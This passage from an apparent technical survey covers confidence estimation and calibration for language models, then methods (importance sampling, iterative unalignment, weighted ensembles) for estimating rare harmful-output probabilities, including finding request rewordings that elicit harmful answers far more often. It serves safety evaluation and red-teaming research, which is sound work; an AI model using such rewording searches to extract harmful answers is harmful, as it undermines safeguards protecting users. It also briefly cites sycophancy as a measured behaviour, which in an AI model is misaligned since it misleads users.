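When a model's answer is reliable, small changes to the prompt should not alter it. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* to train a confidence predictor that needs only text. In one example, the model is given a passage about the Normans and asked which country Normandy is in. The answer remains France when a sentence is repeated, but it changes to Denmark when the sentences are reordered, to Norway when common words such as "the" are removed, and to Iceland when the passage is translated into French and back.

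The fifth of the six tests keeps the input unchanged and generates five responses with different decoding methods. The sixth splits a longer response into parts and uses a second model to check whether the parts contradict each other. For each of the first five tests, the researchers count the different meanings among the responses and measure how many words the responses share on average. The sixth test produces a single number.

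A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combines these features $f_i$ into a confidence score:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i f_i)}}$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to questions with known answers. Suppose there are only two features, and the fit gives a constant of 1, a weight of −1 for the number of meanings, and a weight of 2 for word overlap. A question with one meaning and an overlap of 0.9 then scores 0.86, while a question with four meanings and an overlap of 0.3 scores 0.08.

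Pedapati and colleagues tested the method on question answering with GPT-4 and three smaller models, and on summaries with two others. They report AUROC gains of more than 10 percent over existing text-only methods in some cases. A classifier fitted to one model's responses also worked, without refitting, on other models answering questions from the same dataset. This could help a tester who has many labelled answers from an old model and few from a new one. It also supports the idea behind surrogates that models tend to show similar signs of difficulty.

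The classifier's score predicts whether a response is similar enough to a reference answer, rather than whether it is true. The researchers choose the similarity measure and the cut-off used to label responses as correct during training. A correct answer in unusual words could therefore be labelled incorrect, and the classifier would learn to give such answers low scores.

The responses it uses don't give the emission probability either. Four of the tests change the input, so they sample from different distributions. The fifth takes one response from greedy decoding, one from beam search and only three from random sampling, so the share of the five with a given meaning isn't an estimate of how often the model would produce that meaning. This test is also hard to repeat on a current closed model. Recent Claude models, for example, don't accept the low temperatures needed for anything close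 to greedy decoding. A tester could easily replace those responses with ordinary samples, but would then have to fit the weights again.

### Which methods measure the probability of an output

Only repeated sampling from the model itself estimates how likely that model is to give a particular output. The share of responses in a meaning group is such an estimate, and it has the same random error as any other count. In the planet example, 7 of 10 responses meant Saturn, and the Wilson interval for that probability runs from 40 to 89 percent. That interval may be narrow enough for deciding whether to double-check an answer, but it is far too wide for a safety claim.

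| Method | What the number estimates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Counting responses in an event | Emission probability of the event | Many responses |
| Share of one meaning group | Emission probability of that meaning; also a predictor of correctness | Many responses and a way to group them |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of emission probability over meanings; also a predictor of correctness | Many responses and a way to group them |
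| Stated percentage | Correctness only | One response |
| Probability of "true" | Correctness only | One token probability, or many verdicts |
| Surrogate model | Emission probability for the surrogate; for the closed model, correctness only | One response and a readable second model |
| Classifier on changed inputs | Correctness only | Responses to changed inputs and labelled examples |

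## Checking whether the numbers can be trusted

The computed probability of a response may not match how often the model writes it, which points to a bug or the wrong settings. Sampling responses from the model is enough to detect this mismatch. Even when the computed probability is correct, a confidence score based on it may be a poor guide to whether answers are right, and testing that requires questions with known answers.

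### Does the response appear as often as computed?

If a response has probability $p$, it appears $np$ times on average in $n$ independent samples, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The response "Four legs." had a computed probability of 0.677, so in 200 samples it should appear about 135 times, with a standard deviation of 6.6. About 95 percent of such tests should give a count within 13 of 135.

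This check catches large mistakes, but small ones take many more samples to detect. A program that starts one token late gives a probability of 0.75, which predicts 150 occurrences in 200 samples, give or take 12. A typical count of 135 would expose the error. A program that leaves out the end token gives 0.684, and detecting that error would take nearly 20,000 samples.

Most responses are too rare to check individually by counting samples, but a tester can pool them. For example, the tester could take 1,000 inputs, compute the probability of one chosen response to each, and draw one sample per input. The expected number of samples that match the chosen response is the sum of the 1,000 probabilities. If they average 0.05, there should be about 50 matches, give or take 13. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so it is better to compare predicted and actual counts separately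 for low, medium and high probabilities.

### Calibration and two ways to measure it

The same comparison can test a confidence score if we count how often the answer is correct instead of how often the response appears. A score is calibrated if, among answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its score can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

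Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

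$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct.

| Confidence | Correct | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 60 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.60 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| All answers | 130 of 200 | ECE = 0.10 | Brier score = 0.245 |

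If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model reports $c$, the expected squared error is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Honest reporting minimises it, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The formula also splits the 0.245 into two parts. Changing the 0.9s to 0.7s would lower the Brier score to 0.225, so miscalibration accounts for 0.02. The other 0.225 comes from how hard it is to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and relabelling the confidence levels can't reduce it. (For events as rare as one in a million, squared errors are too small to separate good forecasts from bad ones, and forecasters need other scoring rules.)

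ECE is easier to read but also easier to manipulate. Reporting 0.65 for all 200 answers would bring it to zero. Combining bins can also hide errors. If 80 of the answers at 0.6 were correct instead of 60, the ECE would be 0.20 with separate bins but zero with a single bin, because average confidence and average accuracy would both be 0.75.

Small samples, by contrast, raise ECE. If 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model fall evenly into ten bins, chance alone typically produces an ECE of about 0.07. A difference of 0.02 between two models on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

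### A good ranking with bad numbers

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its score is 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because every correct answer outranks every wrong one, but the ECE is 0.485 and the Brier score is 0.48, both very poor. A threshold of 0.985 would separate the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even though someone who read 0.98 as "almost certainly right" would be wrong every time. A good AUROC is therefore enough if the score is only used to choose which answers a person reviews. Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability and weighs it against the consequences of an error.

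The same split shows up in real data. In the comparison by Hobelsberger and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, sequence probability ranked answers to yes/no questions (the BoolQ benchmark) slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.673 against 0.646. Its ECE was slightly worse. These are the calibration errors on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Stated confidence, one response | Sequence probability, rescaled | Sequence probability with agreement, rescaled |
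|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.335 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

To get the rescaled scores, the researchers took each answer's negative log-probability and stretched the values so that the most probable answer in the test set scored 1 and the least probable 2 percent scored 0. This barely affects the ranking but largely determines the ECE. On BoolQ, the rescaled scores averaged 0.59, while 79 percent of the answers were right. The same answer would get a different score if the other questions in the test set changed. The last two columns therefore reflect this particular rescaling and don't show how well calibrated the model's raw probabilities are.

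Scores can still be useful for filtering answers when they are not well calibrated. Keeping only answers whose combined score exceeded 0.8 raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 61 to 87 percent, but discarded 47 percent of the answers.

### The best method depends on the questions

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods, the most of any recent comparison. The tests used models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families on trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two methods that compare sampled answers with each other, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Deg measures how similar the answers are on average, and EigV counts the different meanings among them on a continuous scale. Results also depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

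*Why Don't You Know?* helps to explain that kind of instability. Its authors wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that nobody can answer without asking for clarification. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. They measured how well each method picks out bad responses with the prediction rejection ratio. This discards the least confident responses step by step, up to 75 percent of them, and tracks the quality of the rest. Discarding at random scores 0 and discarding in the ideal order scores 1. These are averages over five models for five of the 16 methods:

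| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

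Semantic density, which measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the greedy one, performs best when the only problem is missing knowledge. On the full mixture, it does worse than plain sequence probability, and Deg is also much less useful. Deg may have done so well for Ou and colleagues partly because their trivia and mathematics questions mostly have one right answer.

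Good responses look doubtful when a question has several right answers. Models usually settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, which makes bad responses look safe. The five models asked for clarification on at most 3.5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

Averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on questions with one right answer, by far the best result for that model, and 0.625 on questions with several. The 0.921 is somewhat uncertain because GPT-4.1 got only 28 of those 539 questions wrong. The researchers also ran five text-only methods on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering. An agreement method did best on questions with one right answer, but stated confidence did best on the full mixture for both models (0.542 and 0.422). This is a reason to include stated confidence in the comparison when testing a closed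 model on whatever users ask.

*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), is a private test of how well the strongest models state their confidence. They asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that only someone who was there could know. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25 percent confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

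| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 82.7 percent, was not the best calibrated, but its score ties with Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimals. The volunteer is a clearer example of the difference between accuracy and calibration, scoring within 0.002 of both models with 70.5 percent accuracy, which takes a good sense of which answers to doubt. Flash-Lite, a recent release from a leading company, was still badly overconfident.

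### What training after pretraining does

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each was correct, but after post-training they matched much less well.

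Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer open models. They also separated the effect of the training from that of the chat template. These are the ECEs for the larger model of each family on MMLU:

| Model | Pretrained only | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
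| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose at the same time, by 2 to 5 percentage points for these three models. On average across all six models, post-training raised the ECE by 13 points, and the template raised it by nearly 3 more.

They also showed each model an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, placing the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers in the model's own turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn is therefore a simple correction that needs no retraining. But the test covered all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and anything that lowered confidence would have improved the results. The benefit may be smaller for answers that a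 model chooses itself, which are more often right.

The training objectives explain much of the damage to calibration. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent, and nothing in the question shows which is right. Pretraining minimises the negative log-probability of the correct text, which is another proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has an expected reward of $0.6a + 0.4(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability of A. That is highest at $a = 1$, so the model would give A a probability of 1, although A is right only 60 percent of the time.

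Nakkiran and colleagues developed the part of this argument about pretraining into a theory about the meaning of whole answers. They tested it in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. In one Mistral family, fine-tuning on example responses did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferences between responses made it much worse.

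The theory requires that the distribution of final answers be easy to predict from the question alone, and long reasoning breaks that condition. On school mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next one.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is now a standard way to build reasoning models. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, and its average confidence on competition problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They then had the model state a confidence after its reasoning, and rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this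 lowered ECE to 0.128, from 0.435 for the original model, and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, and reports a training method that improves both correctness and calibration.

So post-training doesn't have to ruin calibration. Claude Opus 4.6's results in ConfidenceBench also suggest this, since its stated confidence was well calibrated. Further training doesn't always cause measurable harm either. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), two passes of training that rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with users raised its ECE by 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). There is little public evidence on whether the token probabilities of the leading closed models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no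 calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Recalibrating a score, and when that stops working

A tester who can't retrain the model can still correct its scores. The procedure needs labelled questions that resemble the ones the model will face:

1. Split the questions into a fitting set and a test set.
2. On the fitting set, find a function that turns the raw score into the observed rate of correct answers.
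3. Freeze the function and measure ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the test set.

A common choice is a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

In the worked example, raw scores $s$ of 0.9 and 0.6 should become 0.7 and 0.6, which gives $a \approx 0.25$ and $b \approx 0.31$. A new answer with a raw score of 0.8 gets 0.66. The curve always rises when $a$ is positive, so recalibration corrects the scores without changing the order of the answers or the AUROC, and it can't make an uninformative score informative.

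Combining several scores can improve the ranking as well. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on labelled answers to merge several uncertainty scores into one probability of being correct, and reports that this consistently beats existing methods. Simpler corrections often leave some calibration error. In *Calibration Collapse*, a linear adjustment of the model's outputs cut ECE by 40 to 64 percent but left an ECE of 0.042 for the model trained to agree with users.

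*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained confidence model in daily use at the bank Capital One. It uses the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as Llama processes an answer for customer-support staff. The system hides answers that score too low. Experts labelled the training answers, and one term in the training objective penalises any gap between average confidence and average accuracy in each batch. When the system hid 29.9 percent of answers, 95 percent of the rest were correct. The bank can't release the data, so outsiders can't check the figure or find out whether the score would work elsewhere.

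All such corrections assume that answers with a given score will stay as accurate as they were when the correction was fitted. Suppose the bank launches a new card and staff start asking about it. If answers about the card with a raw score of 0.9 are right only 40 percent of the time, the curve above will still turn 0.9 into 0.7. The distortions found in *Why Don't You Know?* suggest that this could easily happen. A curve fitted only to questions with one right answer would probably score correct answers too low when a question has several, and score answers to ambiguous questions too high, although the researchers didn't test recalibration. The false-alarm rate of a backdoor detector can similarly drift when ordinary traffic changes.

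A new model version, system prompt or decoding setting can have the same effect as new questions. The practical solution is to keep labelling a small random sample of current answers and refit when the gap grows. The sample has to include answers that the filter hid, because otherwise nobody will notice if it starts hiding good ones.

### What a report should state

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in method. For a reader to check such a score, the report also has to give:

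- **The quantity:** whether the number estimates how often a response appears or how likely it is to be correct, with the exact formula and any division by length.
- **The set-up:** model version, prompt, chat template, decoding settings, whether the model reasoned first, and the number of samples per question.
- **The questions:** where they came from, how many there were, how many had several right answers or none, and the model's accuracy on them.
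- **The marking:** who or what judged correctness, how often the judge erred, and how refusals and unreadable answers counted. ConfidenceBench, for instance, replaced them with a random answer at 25 percent confidence.
- **The metrics:** ECE with the number and type of bins, the Brier score beside that of a constant guess, and AUROC, all with intervals. ECE over all four options, as in the MMLU table above, isn't comparable with ECE over chosen answers only.
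- **The fitting:** which data set any rescaling, recalibration curve or threshold, and proof that the test questions were not among them.
- **The filter, if there is one:** accuracy before and after, and the share of answers withheld. Reaching 95 percent is impressive from a starting point of 70 percent and hardly worth the trouble from 94.

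## Estimating very small probabilities for one input

A test with only a few responses per request can badly understate how often a model gives harmful answers. In the test by Angell and colleagues described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 requests with one greedy response per request, and to 74.0 percent with 10,000 samples per request. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share rose from 16.6 to 99.5 percent. Drawing more samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that.

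These figures took more than three million responses per model, which is still too few for the rarest cases. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples will contain none 99 percent of the time. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from statistics and physics that concentrate the sampling where the event is likely and then correct for having done so. The methods in this section keep the input fixed and let the response vary. (Random inputs with greedy decoding need different ones.)

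### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a proposal model, an altered model in which the event is common, and reweights them to recover the event's probability under the original model. Write $P$ for the original model's distribution and $Q$ for the proposal's. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $Q$ gives

$$P(E \mid x) = \sum_y J(x,y)\,P(y \mid x) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\,J(x,y) = E_{y \sim Q}\big[w(y)\,J(x,y)\big]$$

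where $w(y) = P(y \mid x)/Q(y \mid x)$ is the response's weight. The last expression is an average over responses from the proposal, so a tester can estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw $n$ responses from the proposal model.
2. Have the judge mark the hits, which are the responses that belong to the event.
3. Score the exact tokens of each hit with both models, and compute $w = e^{\log P - \log Q}$.
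4. Add up the weights of the hits and divide by $n$, the number of all responses drawn.

Suppose the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A set of 500 ordinary samples has a 95 percent chance of containing no hits, and a single hit would give an estimate of 0.002, which is 20 times too high. Now suppose a proposal model produces 100 hits in 500 samples. A typical hit has a log-probability of −42.0 under the original model and −34.4 under the proposal, so its weight is $e^{-7.6}$, or 0.0005. If that is also the mean weight of the hits, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct value.

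The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability, if the proposal can produce every response in the event that the original model can produce. Truncation can break this condition. If the proposal uses top-k sampling and the original model doesn't, the proposal may be unable to produce some harmful responses, and the estimate then omits their probability without any warning.

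The ideal proposal would write only responses in the event, with the same relative frequencies as the original model. Every weight would then equal $P(E \mid x)$, and one sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because doing so requires knowing the probability in question, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the estimator's variance into a part that comes from having too few hits and a part that comes from uneven weights. In terms of the relative standard error, their result is

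$$\sqrt{\frac{(1 - r) + D}{r\,n}}$$

where $r$ is the share of the proposal's responses that are hits, and $D$ is the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, $r$ is 0.2. With equal weights, $D$ is 0 and the relative error is 9 percent, which ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million responses to match. If $D$ is 8, the error rises to 30 percent.

A common measure of how even the weights are is the effective sample size:

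$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the sum runs over the hits, although some researchers sum over all responses. A hundred hits with equal weights have an ESS of 100. If one hit has 99 times the weight of each of the others, the ESS is about 4, because that hit contributes half the estimate.

### Choosing among proposal models

Angell and colleagues use a copy of the model shifted towards harmful answers by an adjustable amount. A stronger shift produces more hits, but the copy also writes more responses that the original model hardly ever would, which makes the weights uneven. Two further settings keep the copy close to the original.

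The mixing setting $\alpha$ blends the two models' next-token probabilities at every step:

$$Q_{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha)\,Q + \alpha\,P$$

The ratio $P/Q_{\text{mix}}$ for a single token is then at most $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, no token can multiply a response's weight by more than 10.

In the switching setting, the original model generates the rest of the response after a fixed number of tokens. Those later tokens have the same probability under both models, so they don't change the weight. If the switch comes after 20 tokens, the weight of a 300-token response is a product of 20 ratios instead of 300. This should work well when the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

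To choose the three settings, the researchers use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal closest to the ideal one:

1. Sample responses using many randomly chosen settings.
2. Keep the harmful ones, and weight each by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the random settings.
3. For every candidate setting $\phi$, compute $\sum_i w_i \log Q_\phi(y_i)$ over these responses, and pick the setting with the highest total.

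A candidate scores well if it gives high probability to the harmful responses that the original model is most likely to write. The researchers chose the best-scoring setting on a tenth of the requests, then used it for all of them.

They compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the two agreed for most requests. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, with 500 samples enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer.

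The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. An event with a probability of 0.001 produces about ten hits in 10,000 samples, and ten hits give a 95 percent interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The researchers also excluded every request for which ordinary sampling produced no hits. Their estimate for one request to Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with any feasible number of samples.

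There is better evidence that the method finds the riskier wordings of a request. For each of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 ordinary samples from Llama-3.1-8B using the rewording with the highest estimate. They got at least one harmful response for 61 percent of the requests, compared with 11 percent when they used the original wordings.

### Training a proposal model

The shifted copy requires examples of the behaviour, and tuning it requires some hits. Yang and colleagues point out that when the event is rare enough, collecting hits is the original problem again. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a proposal model without any hits.

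Training the proposal requires a search score as well as a judge. A judge that returns 0 for nearly every response doesn't show how to change the model, so the search score has to vary smoothly and rise as the event becomes more likely. It can be imprecise, because the judge still determines which responses count as hits. If the search score also favours some harmless responses, the only harm is wasted samples. Ignoring part of the event is worse, because training may then make the responses in that part even rarer in the proposal than in the original model.

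Training starts from a copy of the original model and repeats these steps, 300 times in the main experiments:

1. Draw 128 responses from the current copy.
2. Adjust the copy to raise the search score, minus a penalty for how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size is below a target, and weaken it if it is above.

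The researchers then freeze the copy, draw fresh responses from it, and apply the ordinary importance-sampling formula. Poor training of the copy makes the estimate noisy but doesn't bias it.

Testing such a method requires events whose true probabilities are known. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 10 percent by counting would take about 100 billion responses. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing events such as "this token appears somewhere in the next 50 tokens". For each ordinary response, they add up the probabilities that the token comes next at each position, stopping if it appears. A token with a probability of $8 \times 10^{-11}$ at each of 50 positions contributes $4 \times 10^{-9}$, even if it never appears. Averaging these sums over about a million responses gave the smallest reference values, near one in a billion, to within 1 or 2 percent. The same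 calculation can be used directly to estimate the probability that a particular token appears, without a proposal model.

The main tests covered 319 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The table gives the number of samples needed for 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, a loose standard. The first row is an average over ten events. The last column compares total computation, including training, with that of ordinary sampling. Values below 1 mean that ordinary sampling takes less computation.

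| Event (GPT-2 Small) | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples after training | Saving in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 tokens | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| The same three words in any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| "the", "was", "people" in that order | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42× |
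| "the", "was", "and" in that order | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× |

For single tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, counting took more than 800 times as much computation as the trained method at every accuracy the researchers plotted. With only 128 samples after training, on average 95 percent of estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. But training takes the same amount of computation however common the event is, so counting took less computation for events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more.

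These events suit the method unusually well because a token's log-probability is an almost perfect search score. There is no comparably good score for an event such as "gives useful instructions for a crime". In a preliminary test, the researchers took a proposal trained for one token and used it on events that also involved other tokens. The error grew as the events differed more from the one used in training. The method's advantage also shrank when an event required several words, particularly if they could appear in any order, because the proposal then has to cover every ordering. The results therefore show that importance sampling can estimate probabilities of one in a billion, but not that it could do so for harmful answers from a large model.

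### Weighted ensemble sampling

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and draw more samples from responses that have started in a promising way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. The method works on a fixed number of partly written responses, which start with equal weights that add up to 1.

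1. **Extend.** The original model continues each response by a few tokens, and the weights stay the same.
2. **Group.** The tester sorts the responses into groups with similar prospects of ending in the event.
3. **Copy or drop.** Each group gets about the same number of places. To fill a place, the tester draws a response from the group, with chances proportional to the weights, so some responses get several copies and others disappear.
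4. **Preserve the total weight.** The places in a group share its old total weight equally.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that belong to the event.

Suppose eight story openings each have a weight of 0.125, and two of them have turned menacing. The six ordinary openings then have a total weight of 0.75, and the two menacing ones have 0.25. If the method gives each group four places, each ordinary opening now has a weight of 0.1875 and each menacing one has 0.0625. Half the effort now goes to the menacing group, which has a quarter of the probability. If one menacing story ends in the event, it adds 0.0625 to the estimate. After many rounds, the method can estimate probabilities far smaller than one divided by the number of responses.

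To see why this is unbiased, give every unfinished response a value, the chance that it will end in the event if the original model completes it. Multiply each value by the response's weight and add up the results. At the start, this total is the probability the tester wants. At the end, every value is 1 or 0, so the total is the estimate. Neither step in between changes the total on average:

- Extending a response can raise or lower its value, but the average over all possible extensions is the value it had before.
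- Suppose a group has total weight $W$ and $n$ places. A response with weight $w_i$ fills $n w_i/W$ places on average, each with weight $W/n$, so its expected weight afterwards is still $w_i$.

This holds for any grouping, even a random one; the grouping affects only the variance. Copying and dropping responses adds a variance of $W^2 V/n$ per group, where $V$ is the variance of the values within the group, so a good grouping puts responses with similar values together. A judge's score is uninformative when a response is only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues group by the model's internal activations at first and switch to the score later.

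They tested several versions on toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model. The reference probability was $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, and each method was allowed 14,336 samples per run. The last row of the table gives the theoretical prediction for ordinary sampling with the same number of samples. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is an older method that uses learned scores to steer partly written responses.

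| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that gave zero | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.00 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.9% | 752 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.79 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 751 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | $2.14 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.00 \times 10^{-5}$ | 91.2% | 4,085 |
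| Angell and colleagues' method | $1.67 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.72 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.9% | 747 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | $1.37 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.31 \times 10^{-5}$ | 12.5% | 732 |
| Ordinary sampling | $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$ | 84% | |

The reference value is too uncertain to rank the methods by how far their mean estimates are from it, as Liu and colleagues do. It comes from about 13 hits in a million samples, so its 95 percent interval runs from roughly $0.7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and includes every mean except that of the random groups. The standard deviations are more informative. The best weighted ensemble has about half the variance of ordinary sampling, so it needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The two proposal-based methods have more variance than ordinary sampling. But all three methods rarely return zero, whereas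 ordinary sampling usually does.

The researchers also tested three kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples. For two of them, the reference probabilities were 2.6 and 3.8 percent, high enough that counting would have been about as precise. For the third, illegal goods, the reference probability was 0.25 percent. The weighted ensemble estimated 0.31 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for counting. These results come from only five runs per method.

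Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when someone changes the definition of the event after sampling. In another story test, the researchers reused the old samples after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. The best weighted ensembles gave estimates within about 2 percent of the new reference. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58 percent too low, because its proposal concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely generated the milder ones that now counted.

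### Rewriting one response many times

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, build a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response is a modified version of the one before. At every step, they cut the current response at a random point and have the original model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the result according to a score $s(y)$, such as how hard the text is to read. The aim is to sample from a tilted distribution proportional to

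$$P(y \mid x)\,e^{b\,s(y)}$$

where $b$ sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. For responses of a fixed length, the chain always accepts a new ending that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it by $d$ with probability $e^{-bd}$. If $b$ is 0.5, a drop of 2 points has a 37 percent chance of acceptance.

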